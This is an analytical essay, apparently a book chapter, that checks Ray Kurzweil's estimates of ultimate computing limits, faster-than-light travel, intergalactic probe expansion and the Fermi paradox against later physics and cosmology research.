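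Kurzweil gives Zeus a peak of 10^61 cps and an allowance of 2.6 × 10^32 bit erasures per second, which go mostly on errors caused by cosmic rays and quantum effects. Dividing one by the other, only about one operation in 4 × 10^28 may erase a bit. If every operation did, Zeus would need at least 3 × 10^40 watts at room temperature, the output of some 70 trillion suns. With the allowance, Landauer's minimum comes to less than a trillion watts. (The peak figure itself calls for caution. Kurzweil also quotes Uranos, Sandberg's design for a set of shells around the Sun, which has twenty times as many processing nodes but ten billion times fewer calculations per second. He doesn't account for so large a difference.)

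Slower parts are sometimes better at this scale. In *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg points out that slower reversible circuits run cooler, so the machine can be larger before it overheats. Halving the clock speed permits a machine with eight times the volume and nearly six times the total output. But the larger machine is less unified, because more of its subsystems are too far apart to work in step.

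### From the solar system to the universe

Kurzweil calls his figure of 10^80 calculations per second for the solar system a crude upper bound. He counts 1.7 × 10^26 kilograms of matter there, excluding the Sun and all hydrogen and helium. The cold computer he expects by 2100 would need about six times as much, so its builders would have to make computers out of hydrogen and helium or mine the Sun.

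Kurzweil's figure for the universe, 10^90 cps, is much too low. Endnote 98 describes Lloyd's method, which is to calculate the total energy in the universe from the observed density of matter (about one hydrogen atom per cubic metre) and divide it by Planck's constant. The method is sound, but it doesn't give 10^90. Kurzweil puts the number of particles in the universe at 10^80. If those are hydrogen atoms, their mass-energy is 1.5 × 10^70 joules, and dividing that by Planck's constant gives about 2 × 10^103 cps.

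In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd (2002) calculated how much computation the universe could have performed so far. He multiplied the energy density of matter, ρc^2, by the volume that light has had time to cross, roughly (ct)^3, and divided by ħ to get operations per second. Over the age of the universe, this comes to at most 10^120 operations on 10^90 bits. The universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old, so the rate is roughly 10^102 to 10^103 operations per second.

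Kurzweil's other numbers also contradict his total of 10^90 cps for the universe. He says the Milky Way has 10^11 stars. At 10^80 cps for each star and its planets, our galaxy alone would reach 10^91 cps, ten times that total. With roughly 10^22 stars, the observable universe would reach 10^102 cps, in line with Lloyd's figure. The 10^90 figure can't be for cold computing either, which would come to about 10^95 cps. Kurzweil may have confused computing speed with the number of bits he says the universe can hold, which is also 10^90.

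The error hardly affects his conclusion. The book's appendix gives the growth curve as an equation for the cps that a thousand dollars buys:

cps = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11).

On this curve, a trillion dollars buys 10^90 cps in 2123 and 10^103 cps in 2134. Both dates are well before 2200, as Kurzweil claimed. If saturation is limited by light-speed travel, the correction matters even less, because the journey takes billions of years. But a ten-trillion-fold error moves the date by only eleven years, so the date depends almost entirely on the curve.

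### The curve since 2005

In 2005 Kurzweil held that the computing power a dollar buys was doubling about once a year, and that the doubling time was getting shorter. In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he reports that a dollar buys 11,200 times as much as in 2005, a doubling about every sixteen months. At that rate, the increase took about eighteen years. Yearly doubling over the same period would have multiplied computing power per dollar by 262,000, and his equation predicts about 220,000. The actual increase was therefore about a twentieth of what he expected.

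Computing continued to grow exponentially after 2005, but its doubling time became longer, so the growth was not double-exponential. Kurzweil's dates for the cosmos depend on double-exponential growth far more than his dates for the next few decades do. The table starts both trends from the level his equation gives for 2005 and, as he does, leaves out travel time.

| Milestone | Kurzweil's 2005 equation | Steady doubling every 16 months |
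|---|---|---|
| $1,000 buys 10^26 cps, his estimate for all human brains | 2049 | 2070s |
| $1,000 buys 10^42 cps, the cold ceiling for a kilogram | 2078 | 2140s |
| $1 trillion buys 10^80 cps, the hot ceiling for the solar system | 2114 | 2270s |
| $1 trillion buys 10^103 cps, the corrected figure for the universe | 2134 | 2370s |

Lloyd and Ng made a similar projection in 2004, writing that if Moore's law could continue, people would be able to buy the ultimate laptop in the middle of the twenty-third century. A thousand dollars buys that much computing around 2090 on Kurzweil's curve.

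Progress may turn out to be faster than steady doubling. Kurzweil expects it to speed up when machines design their successors, which they did little of between 2005 and 2023. But this is a prediction, and the record he used in 2005 to support an ever-shorter doubling time now supports it less well.

Theodore Modis, a physicist who makes forecasts from growth curves, doubts that the exponential will last at all. In nature, he argues, such growth is the early part of an S-curve. The standard equation is

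dx/dt = rx(1 − x/M),

where x is the thing that grows, r its initial growth rate and M its limit. While x is tiny compared with M, the bracket is almost 1 and growth looks exponential. Growth is fastest when x reaches half of M, and after that it slows until it stops.

Kurzweil accepts that this happens to each technology, just as rabbits in Australia multiplied until they reached the limits of their habitat. He replies that in computing a new paradigm has taken over each time the old one ran out. Electromechanical calculators gave way to relays, then to vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and he expects three-dimensional molecular computing to come next. Later events partly support him. Intel had already hit what it called a thermal wall in 2004, when ever-faster single processors became too hot. It switched to putting several processors on a chip, and computing power per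 dollar kept rising.

But four successful handovers don't guarantee all the others he needs, and a series of S-curves can itself flatten. The longer doubling time could be the start of that flattening or only a temporary slowdown. Lloyd's limits can't settle the question, because they leave a great deal of room above today's computers and Modis's M could lie anywhere in it. Lloyd called Moore's law "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature" and expected it to break down at some point.

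### Computation over all time

Calculations per second measure how fast minds could think, not how much they could think in total. In "Time Without End" (1979), the physicist Freeman Dyson argued that life in a universe that expands forever could have infinitely many thoughts on a finite store of energy. Its minds would cool with the universe and think more slowly. At temperature T, they would think at a rate proportional to T but use energy at a rate proportional to T^2. If T falls at a suitable pace, say as 1/t^(3/4) over time t, the total number of thoughts is infinite but the total energy used is finite. Cold bodies also radiate heat very slowly, so Dyson proposed that the minds hibernate for longer and longer stretches to get rid of their waste heat. With hibernation and a slower fall in temperature, they could still have infinitely many thoughts on finite energy.

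Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman answered Dyson in 2000, after astronomers had found that the universe's expansion is speeding up. If it keeps accelerating, there is a horizon from beyond which no signal can ever arrive, and that horizon gives off faint radiation at about 3 × 10^-30 kelvins. Dyson's minds can't cool below that temperature, so each thought requires some minimum amount of energy. The acceleration also limits how much energy they can collect, so they can have only a finite number of thoughts.

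That number might still depend on when the computation happens. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), Sandberg and colleagues proposed that advanced civilisations are aestivating, lying dormant until the universe cools, as some animals do through a hot season. The energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to temperature, and the radiation that fills space will cool from about 3 kelvins to a final 3 × 10^-30 kelvins. A joule will then erase 10^30 times as many bits. The mass-energy of the solar system could therefore erase about 7 × 10^69 bits today and 7 × 10^99 at the final temperature. This would explain why we see no aliens. It would also make Kurzweil's expansion a mistake, because a civilisation that ran its computers at full capacity in the twenty-second century would get nearly the fewest possible erasures from its fuel.

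Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) rejected the thermodynamics behind the proposal in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*. Bennett had earlier shown that all computing could be reversible. They argue that the resource a civilisation uses up is negentropy, the gap between how disordered a system is and how disordered it could become. One bit of negentropy can erase one bit of error at any temperature. For example, an engine running on the heat flow between a hot body and a cold one can erase bits, pushing the resulting disorder into the colder body, until their temperatures are equal. If S is the initial entropy of the pair and S_max the most they can hold, both in units of Boltzmann's constant, the engine can erase (S_max − S)/ln 2 bits. This process doesn't involve the background radiation, so waiting for it to cool gains nothing.

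Waiting would help only after a civilisation had taken control of all the matter it could reach and used up every such difference. It would then have one lukewarm stock of matter and a slowly cooling sky. If it used each small drop in the sky's temperature separately, the gain from each would be proportional to the square of the drop, and the total would approach zero as the drops got smaller. If it waited and used the whole difference at once, the number of bits it could erase would grow in proportion to 1/T, where T is the final temperature, as Sandberg and colleagues say. Bennett and colleagues caution that both sides treat the background radiation as an infinite heat sink, an assumption that may not hold in the real universe.

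The universe is still far from that condition, because its stars are much hotter than the space around them. Bennett and colleagues conclude that, for now, the cooling sky gives a civilisation an extra reason to take control of as much matter as it can, "even the parts that are thermalized and inert".

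## How fast and how far intelligence could spread

A civilisation that has used up the matter around its own star must travel to get more, and a speed limit on travel puts an end to exponential growth. Suppose it expands in every direction at the speed of light, c. After t years it has reached a sphere of volume

V = (4/3)π(ct)^3.

A sphere of intelligence expanding at a constant speed doubles in volume each time its age increases by 26 percent, because the cube root of 2 is about 1.26. The next doubling takes 26 years after the first century, 260 years after the first thousand, and 260,000 years after the first million. Kurzweil expects computing power to double every year or faster. The sphere doubles that fast only for about the first four years, before it has reached the nearest star.

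Probes launched in 2100 could travel at most 100 light years by 2200, Kurzweil's latest date for filling the universe. Space near the Sun contains about 0.004 stars per cubic light year, so roughly 17,000 stars lie within that distance. Even if each star's system reached 10^80 cps, the solar system's hot ceiling, as soon as a probe arrived, the total would be less than 2 × 10^84 cps. Kurzweil's figure for the universe, 10^90 cps, is about 600,000 times larger, and the corrected figure of 10^103 cps is about six billion billion times larger. His growth curve requires even faster expansion, since it rises from 10^80 to 10^90 cps between 2114 and 2123, and light from the Sun passes only about ten stars in nine years.

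Intelligence could fill the universe in centuries rather than billions of years only if it got around the speed-of-light limit. Kurzweil suggests that wormholes or a change in the speed of light could make this possible.

### Wormholes

A wormhole is a tunnel through space whose two mouths may be much further apart outside than inside. Kurzweil borrows an example from the physicist Kip Thorne, in which engineers keep one mouth on Earth and send the other by rocket to the star Vega, 25 light years away, at 99.995 percent of light speed. A clock moving at speed v runs slow by the factor

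γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²),

which is 100 here. The trip takes 25 years by Earth's clocks and a hundredth of that, three months, by the ship's. Seen through the tunnel, the clocks at the two mouths stay in step. Someone on Earth could therefore enter three months after launch and step out at Vega.

Kurzweil's arithmetic is right, but the tunnel joins Earth as it is three months after launch to Vega as it is 25 years after launch. If engineers did the same with a galaxy ten billion light years away, people on Earth in 2200 might walk through to it, but they would arrive in a universe more than ten billion years older. The galaxies would still fill up on the slow timetable, even though the fast one would be true for these travellers. Kurzweil also suggests that such links could extend "millions of billions of light years", but the travelling mouth has to cross ordinary space, and the expansion of the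 universe puts anything that distant permanently out of reach.

The same time difference creates a more serious problem. If the ship turned round at Vega and came home at the same speed, 50 years would pass on Earth and six months on board. A person who entered the mouth on the ship in year 50 would come out of the other mouth six months after launch, more than 49 years before she went in. Michael Morris, Thorne and Ulvi Yurtsever argued in 1988 that a civilisation able to maintain a wormhole for interstellar travel could turn it into a time machine. Kurzweil uses their paper for the engineering but doesn't mention the time machine. Stephen Hawking later argued that the laws of physics forbid time machines. If he is right, something must prevent the wormhole from becoming one.

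Keeping the tunnel open is also difficult. Light rays converge as they enter a wormhole and spread apart as they leave. The gravity of ordinary matter makes rays converge, so spreading them takes "exotic" matter, with negative energy density. Kurzweil mentions improvements by Matt Visser that might let humans pass through. *Traversable wormholes* (Visser, 1989) describes designs in which a traveller never touches the exotic matter, but the wormhole still needs some. Quantum theory allows small amounts of negative energy, for example between two metal plates very close together. Nobody knows whether it allows enough, in the right arrangement, to keep a shortcut open.

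Physicists have since found wormholes that a traveller could in theory cross, but they are not shortcuts. In *Traversable Wormholes via a Double Trace Deformation*, Gao, Jafferis and Wall (2016) started with a wormhole that normally pinches off before anything can cross. They added a direct interaction between its two ends, which produced enough negative energy to let a signal through. But the interaction has to link the ends from outside, so a signal can't use the wormhole to outrun light. In *Humanly traversable wormholes*, Maldacena and Milekhin (2020) described one large enough for a person to survive the crossing, if a speculative theory with an extra dimension is correct. The traveller could cross a large part of the galaxy in under a second by her own watch, but many thousands of years would pass outside, longer than light would take by the ordinary route.

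These results remove much of the encouragement Kurzweil took from the 1988 paper, though they don't rule out every shortcut. The wormholes physicists understand best obey the limit he wants to avoid.

### Changing the speed of light

Kurzweil's other suggestion depends on measurements of the fine-structure constant, α, which sets the strength of electric and magnetic forces. The speed of light appears in its formula,

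α = e²/(4πε₀ħc),

along with the electron's charge e, the electric constant ε₀ and Planck's reduced constant ħ. A change in α could therefore mean that c had changed, though it could equally mean that one of the others had.

One measurement comes from Oklo in Gabon, where a natural deposit of uranium ran as a nuclear reactor about two billion years ago. How readily some of the atoms there absorbed neutrons depended very sensitively on α, and can be worked out from the isotopes left in the rock. In 2004 Steven Lamoreaux and Justin Torgerson calculated that α had changed by 4.5 parts in 10^8 since the reactor ran. Two years later Lamoreaux and other colleagues used a more realistic model of the reactor and found no significant change.

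The other measurement comes from the astronomer John Webb, who reported in 2001 that light from 68 quasars, very bright and distant galaxies, showed α to have been several parts per million smaller in the past. Astronomers later found distortions in the instruments' wavelength scales that could account for most of the effect. In 2022 a team using a more accurate spectrograph found no change in α towards one bright quasar, to within about two parts per million. Comparisons of atomic clocks in Germany now limit any present drift in α to a few parts in 10^19 per year.

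Even the original Oklo result, interpreted entirely as a change in the speed of light, would have shortened the 25-year trip to Vega by only 35 seconds. Kurzweil answers that engineers take subtle effects and amplify them, which is often true, but in this case they no longer have an effect to amplify.

Kurzweil is right to reject a third possibility, using quantum entanglement to send messages. Measurements on two entangled particles can agree however far apart the particles are. Nicolas Gisin's team found such agreement between photons seven miles apart near Geneva. But each result is random, and nothing done to one particle changes the odds for the other. If Alice measures her particle, Bob still sees a 50–50 mixture of outcomes, as he would if she had done nothing. They can discover the match only by comparing results through ordinary signals. Kurzweil notes that this shared randomness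 is useful for making secret keys.

### Crossing to other galaxies below light speed

Even without a shortcut, a civilisation could spread very widely. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out how humanity might send a probe to every galaxy it could reach. They assumed that engineers will eventually be able to copy anything nature does and automate any task people can do.

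The project begins with a square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power machines that mine the planet and launch the material into orbit around the Sun to form more solar collectors. These collectors beam power back to speed up the mining. If it takes five years to turn rock into a working collector, Mercury is completely dismantled in 31 years, and its material forms a swarm that captures most of the Sun's light.

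Each probe carries a replicator, a machine that can build copies of itself, together with the AI to run it. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that it weighs 30 grams. The smallest acorns weigh about a gram, they point out, and an acorn builds a tree that makes more acorns. Fixed launchers such as magnetic guns accelerate the probe, so it needs fuel only to stop. To slow down by Δv, a rocket must start with a mass m₀ that satisfies

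Δv = c tanh[(u/c) ln(m₀/m₁)],

where m₁ is the mass that remains and u measures how much push the fuel gives. Fission is weak enough that stopping a 30-gram replicator from half the speed of light takes about 31 tonnes of rocket. Fusion could stop it from 80 percent of light speed with 14 tonnes, but from 99 percent it would need more than a billion tonnes.

| Launch speed | Rocket for stopping | Mass of one probe | Furthest reach, in light years | Galaxies reached | Time to collect the launch energy |
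|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | Fission | 35 tonnes | 4.0 billion | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| 80% | Fusion | 15 tonnes | 7.6 billion | 762 million | 6 hours |
| 99% | Antimatter | 5 kg | 13.3 billion | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

The last column is calculated with the swarm's whole output going into launches and with an allowance for losses on the way. At 99 percent of light speed, a grain of dust weighing 1.5 billionths of a gram would hit a probe with the energy of a grenade, so the plan calls for 40 probes to each galaxy. Two are enough at the slower speeds.

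Kurzweil thinks nanobots could travel at nearly light speed because they are so small. Their size does reduce the energy needed to launch them, but he doesn't explain how the first ones would stop. Armstrong and Sandberg's design includes a way to stop, and its conclusion holds even if the replicator is much heavier than they hope. With a 500-tonne replicator, collecting the energy would take between about 750 and 11,400 years, which is still very short compared with a journey of billions of years. Nobody has shown that a machine can coast through intergalactic space for that long and still work when it arrives.

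### The edge of the reachable universe

No probe can reach most of the galaxies that astronomers can see. The universe is expanding, so a journey gets longer while the traveller is making it. Cosmologists describe the expansion with a scale factor a(t), which is 1 today and 2 when distances between groups of galaxies have doubled. In terms of today's distances, light leaving now can travel at most

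r = ∫ c dt / a(t), taken from now to the infinite future.

In the standard model of cosmology, dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, has a constant density. The scale factor eventually grows exponentially, doubling every 12 billion years, and the integral adds up to a finite distance. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts it at 16.5 billion light years, compared with 46.4 billion for the observable universe. This reachable universe contains about 20 billion galaxies, or 5 percent of those in the observable one. (His count is higher than Armstrong and Sandberg's partly because they counted only bright galaxies.)

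A probe travelling at a steady fraction of light speed covers that fraction of the distance light can, so at half light speed it could reach 8.25 billion light years. Armstrong and Sandberg's fission probes get only about half that far, because the expansion of the universe slows a coasting probe. A probe that stopped along the way and launched again at full speed would lose much less range. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so a civilisation that doubled its range could reach eight times as many galaxies.

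Ord calculates that even at light speed, a civilisation would need 30 billion years to reach half of the reachable galaxies and 100 billion to reach 99 percent of them. About three galaxies move out of reach every year, or one part in five billion of the total, so waiting a million years to prepare would lose only 0.02 percent of them. A traveller from Earth could send a signal back from only about 2 billion of these galaxies, those within 8.2 billion light years. After about 150 billion years, each group of galaxies will be permanently cut off from all the others.

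These limits depend on how dark energy behaves in the future. Cosmologists describe dark energy by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. This ratio is −1 if the density stays constant. If w settles between −1 and −1/3, expansion keeps accelerating and the reachable region stays finite. If w rises permanently above −1/3, the acceleration stops and light can eventually reach any galaxy. If w stays below −1, expansion may eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms.

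In March 2025 the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) team, which maps galaxies from a telescope in Arizona, reported signs that dark energy is weakening. Combined with other observations, its maps favoured a changing dark energy over a constant one by 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations, depending on the supernova data used. Physicists usually require five to claim a discovery. If the trend is real, the boundary may lie further out than Ord calculated, or there may be none. But the maps show only the past, and the simple formula cosmologists fit to them isn't a reliable guide to the next 100 billion years. Even with no boundary, Kurzweil's date would be too early, because probes would still need billions of years to cross the distances.

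### The silent sky

If spreading is this easy, an older civilisation should have done it already. Kurzweil argues that if there were billions of civilisations, most of those ahead of us would be ahead by millions of years. On his timetable they would have begun to spread long ago, and the skies "should be ablaze with intelligent transmissions", but astronomers have found none. He concludes that humanity is probably, though not certainly, in the lead.

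The usual way to estimate how many civilisations exist is the Drake equation, which the astronomer Frank Drake proposed in 1961. Kurzweil does the calculation twice, each time multiplying the number of stars in the galaxy by a series of fractions.

| Factor | Optimistic | Conservative |
|---|---|---|
| Stars in the Milky Way | 10^11 | 10^11 |
| Fraction with planets | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Planets per such star that could support life | 2 | 0.1 |
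| Fraction of those where life begins | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Fraction of those where intelligence evolves | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Fraction of those that use radio | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fraction of the universe's history spent broadcasting | 10^-4 | 10^-6 |
| Civilisations broadcasting now | 1,250,000 | 1.25 |

The conservative answer is about one, and Kurzweil notes that we already know of one. He takes the gap between the two answers as a sign of how little anyone knows.

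Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, showed that accounting for this uncertainty makes an empty galaxy much more likely than average values suggest. In their example, the chance of a civilisation arising at any given star is the product of nine unknown factors, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2. Using the average, 0.1, for each factor gives one civilisation per billion stars, or 100 in a galaxy of 100 billion, and the chance that the galaxy is empty is less than one in 10^43. But if we draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21 percent of the time, because a few small factors can make the product tiny.

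Sandberg and colleagues, using ranges meant to reflect current science, find a 52 percent chance that we are alone in the Milky Way and a 38 percent chance that we are alone in the observable universe, before accounting for our failure to detect other civilisations. Most of the uncertainty is about how often life begins, for which they allow an enormous range. Accounting for the lack of detections raises the chances to between 53 and 99.6 percent for the galaxy and between 39 and 85 percent for the observable universe. Failed searches for radio signals change the figures by only a few points. The highest figures assume that civilisations settle other stars and that we would have noticed if one had reached us.

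Kurzweil's conclusion is therefore reasonable, but it depends mostly on his assumption that civilisations expand. The same assumption makes the silence harder to explain if intelligent life is common. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that probes travelling at half the speed of light could have reached us from 2.6 million galaxies if they had set out two billion years ago.

The economist Robin Hanson thinks expanding civilisations could be common and still out of sight. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) starts from the puzzle that humans seem to have appeared surprisingly early. Suppose intelligent life requires n "hard steps", each so unlikely that it would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing them all within time T is then proportional to T^n. With six steps, a planet that stays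 habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. Many stars will outlast the Sun by trillions of years, so most intelligent life should appear far in the future.

In Hanson's model, "grabby" civilisations, which expand quickly and visibly change the space they occupy, will soon fill the universe and leave no room for anyone new, so only early arrivals can see an empty sky. Kurzweil answers the objection that we are very unlikely to be first by saying that otherwise we wouldn't be here to notice. That doesn't follow on its own, because a species that evolved second could notice its position too. Hanson's model gives a reason latecomers would be missing, but it only requires humans to be early, not first.

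The model has three unknowns: the number of hard steps, the rate at which grabby civilisations appear and the speed at which they spread. Hanson and colleagues estimate the number of steps from the history of life on Earth and the rate by treating our own date as typical. They infer a high speed because we see no such civilisations, and a fast one would arrive soon after its own light. Ignoring the expansion of space, a civilisation that began a billion light years away and spread at 99 percent of light speed would be visible here for only about 10 million years before it arrived.

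On these estimates, grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe, and we would meet one 200 million to 2 billion years from now. Each would end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. A typical share would give our descendants at most about a tenth of a percent of the galaxies Ord says they could reach. Epoch Six might still happen, but mostly through other civilisations. The argument depends heavily on whether planets around small, long-lived stars can support advanced life. If they can't, humans may not have appeared early enough to need the explanation that grabby civilisations provide.

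Astronomers can also look for signs of the expansion. A civilisation that captures a star's light must eventually release the energy as heat, which appears as an infrared glow. A 2015 survey of about 100,000 galaxies found none in which a civilisation was using more than 85 percent of the starlight. In 2024 a Swedish-led team, Project Hephaistos, searched about five million stars in our galaxy for the same glow and found seven candidates, all red dwarfs. Other astronomers soon found radio sources close to three of them in the sky. These sources are probably distant dusty galaxies whose heat contaminated the measurements.

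These surveys would miss a civilisation that uses only a little of its star's light or hides. Ord notes that an expanding civilisation could put off all conspicuous activity in each galaxy until it was too late for the light to warn anyone. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) offers a related explanation, in which machines spread inconspicuously, and recommends searching for their artefacts, for example on the Moon. Kurzweil's objection that billions of civilisations can't all have chosen to hide is much weaker if there are only a few.

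The silence also fits a universe in which nobody expands. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) proposes that this is because intelligent civilisations can't sustain exponential growth. That limit alone wouldn't stop them from expanding, since a civilisation can send out probes without growing exponentially, and the volume it reaches at a fixed speed grows only as the cube of time. But long journeys may be harder than calculations suggest, or civilisations may lose interest in expanding, as Smart's transcension hypothesis implies.

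Astronomers would see an empty sky if we were the first civilisation, but also if expansion always failed, so an empty sky doesn't show which is true. Kurzweil concludes that we are first by assuming that civilisations expand, so he can't use that conclusion as evidence that ours will. A confirmed case of a star surrounded by energy collectors would show that engineering on this scale is possible and that we were not first.
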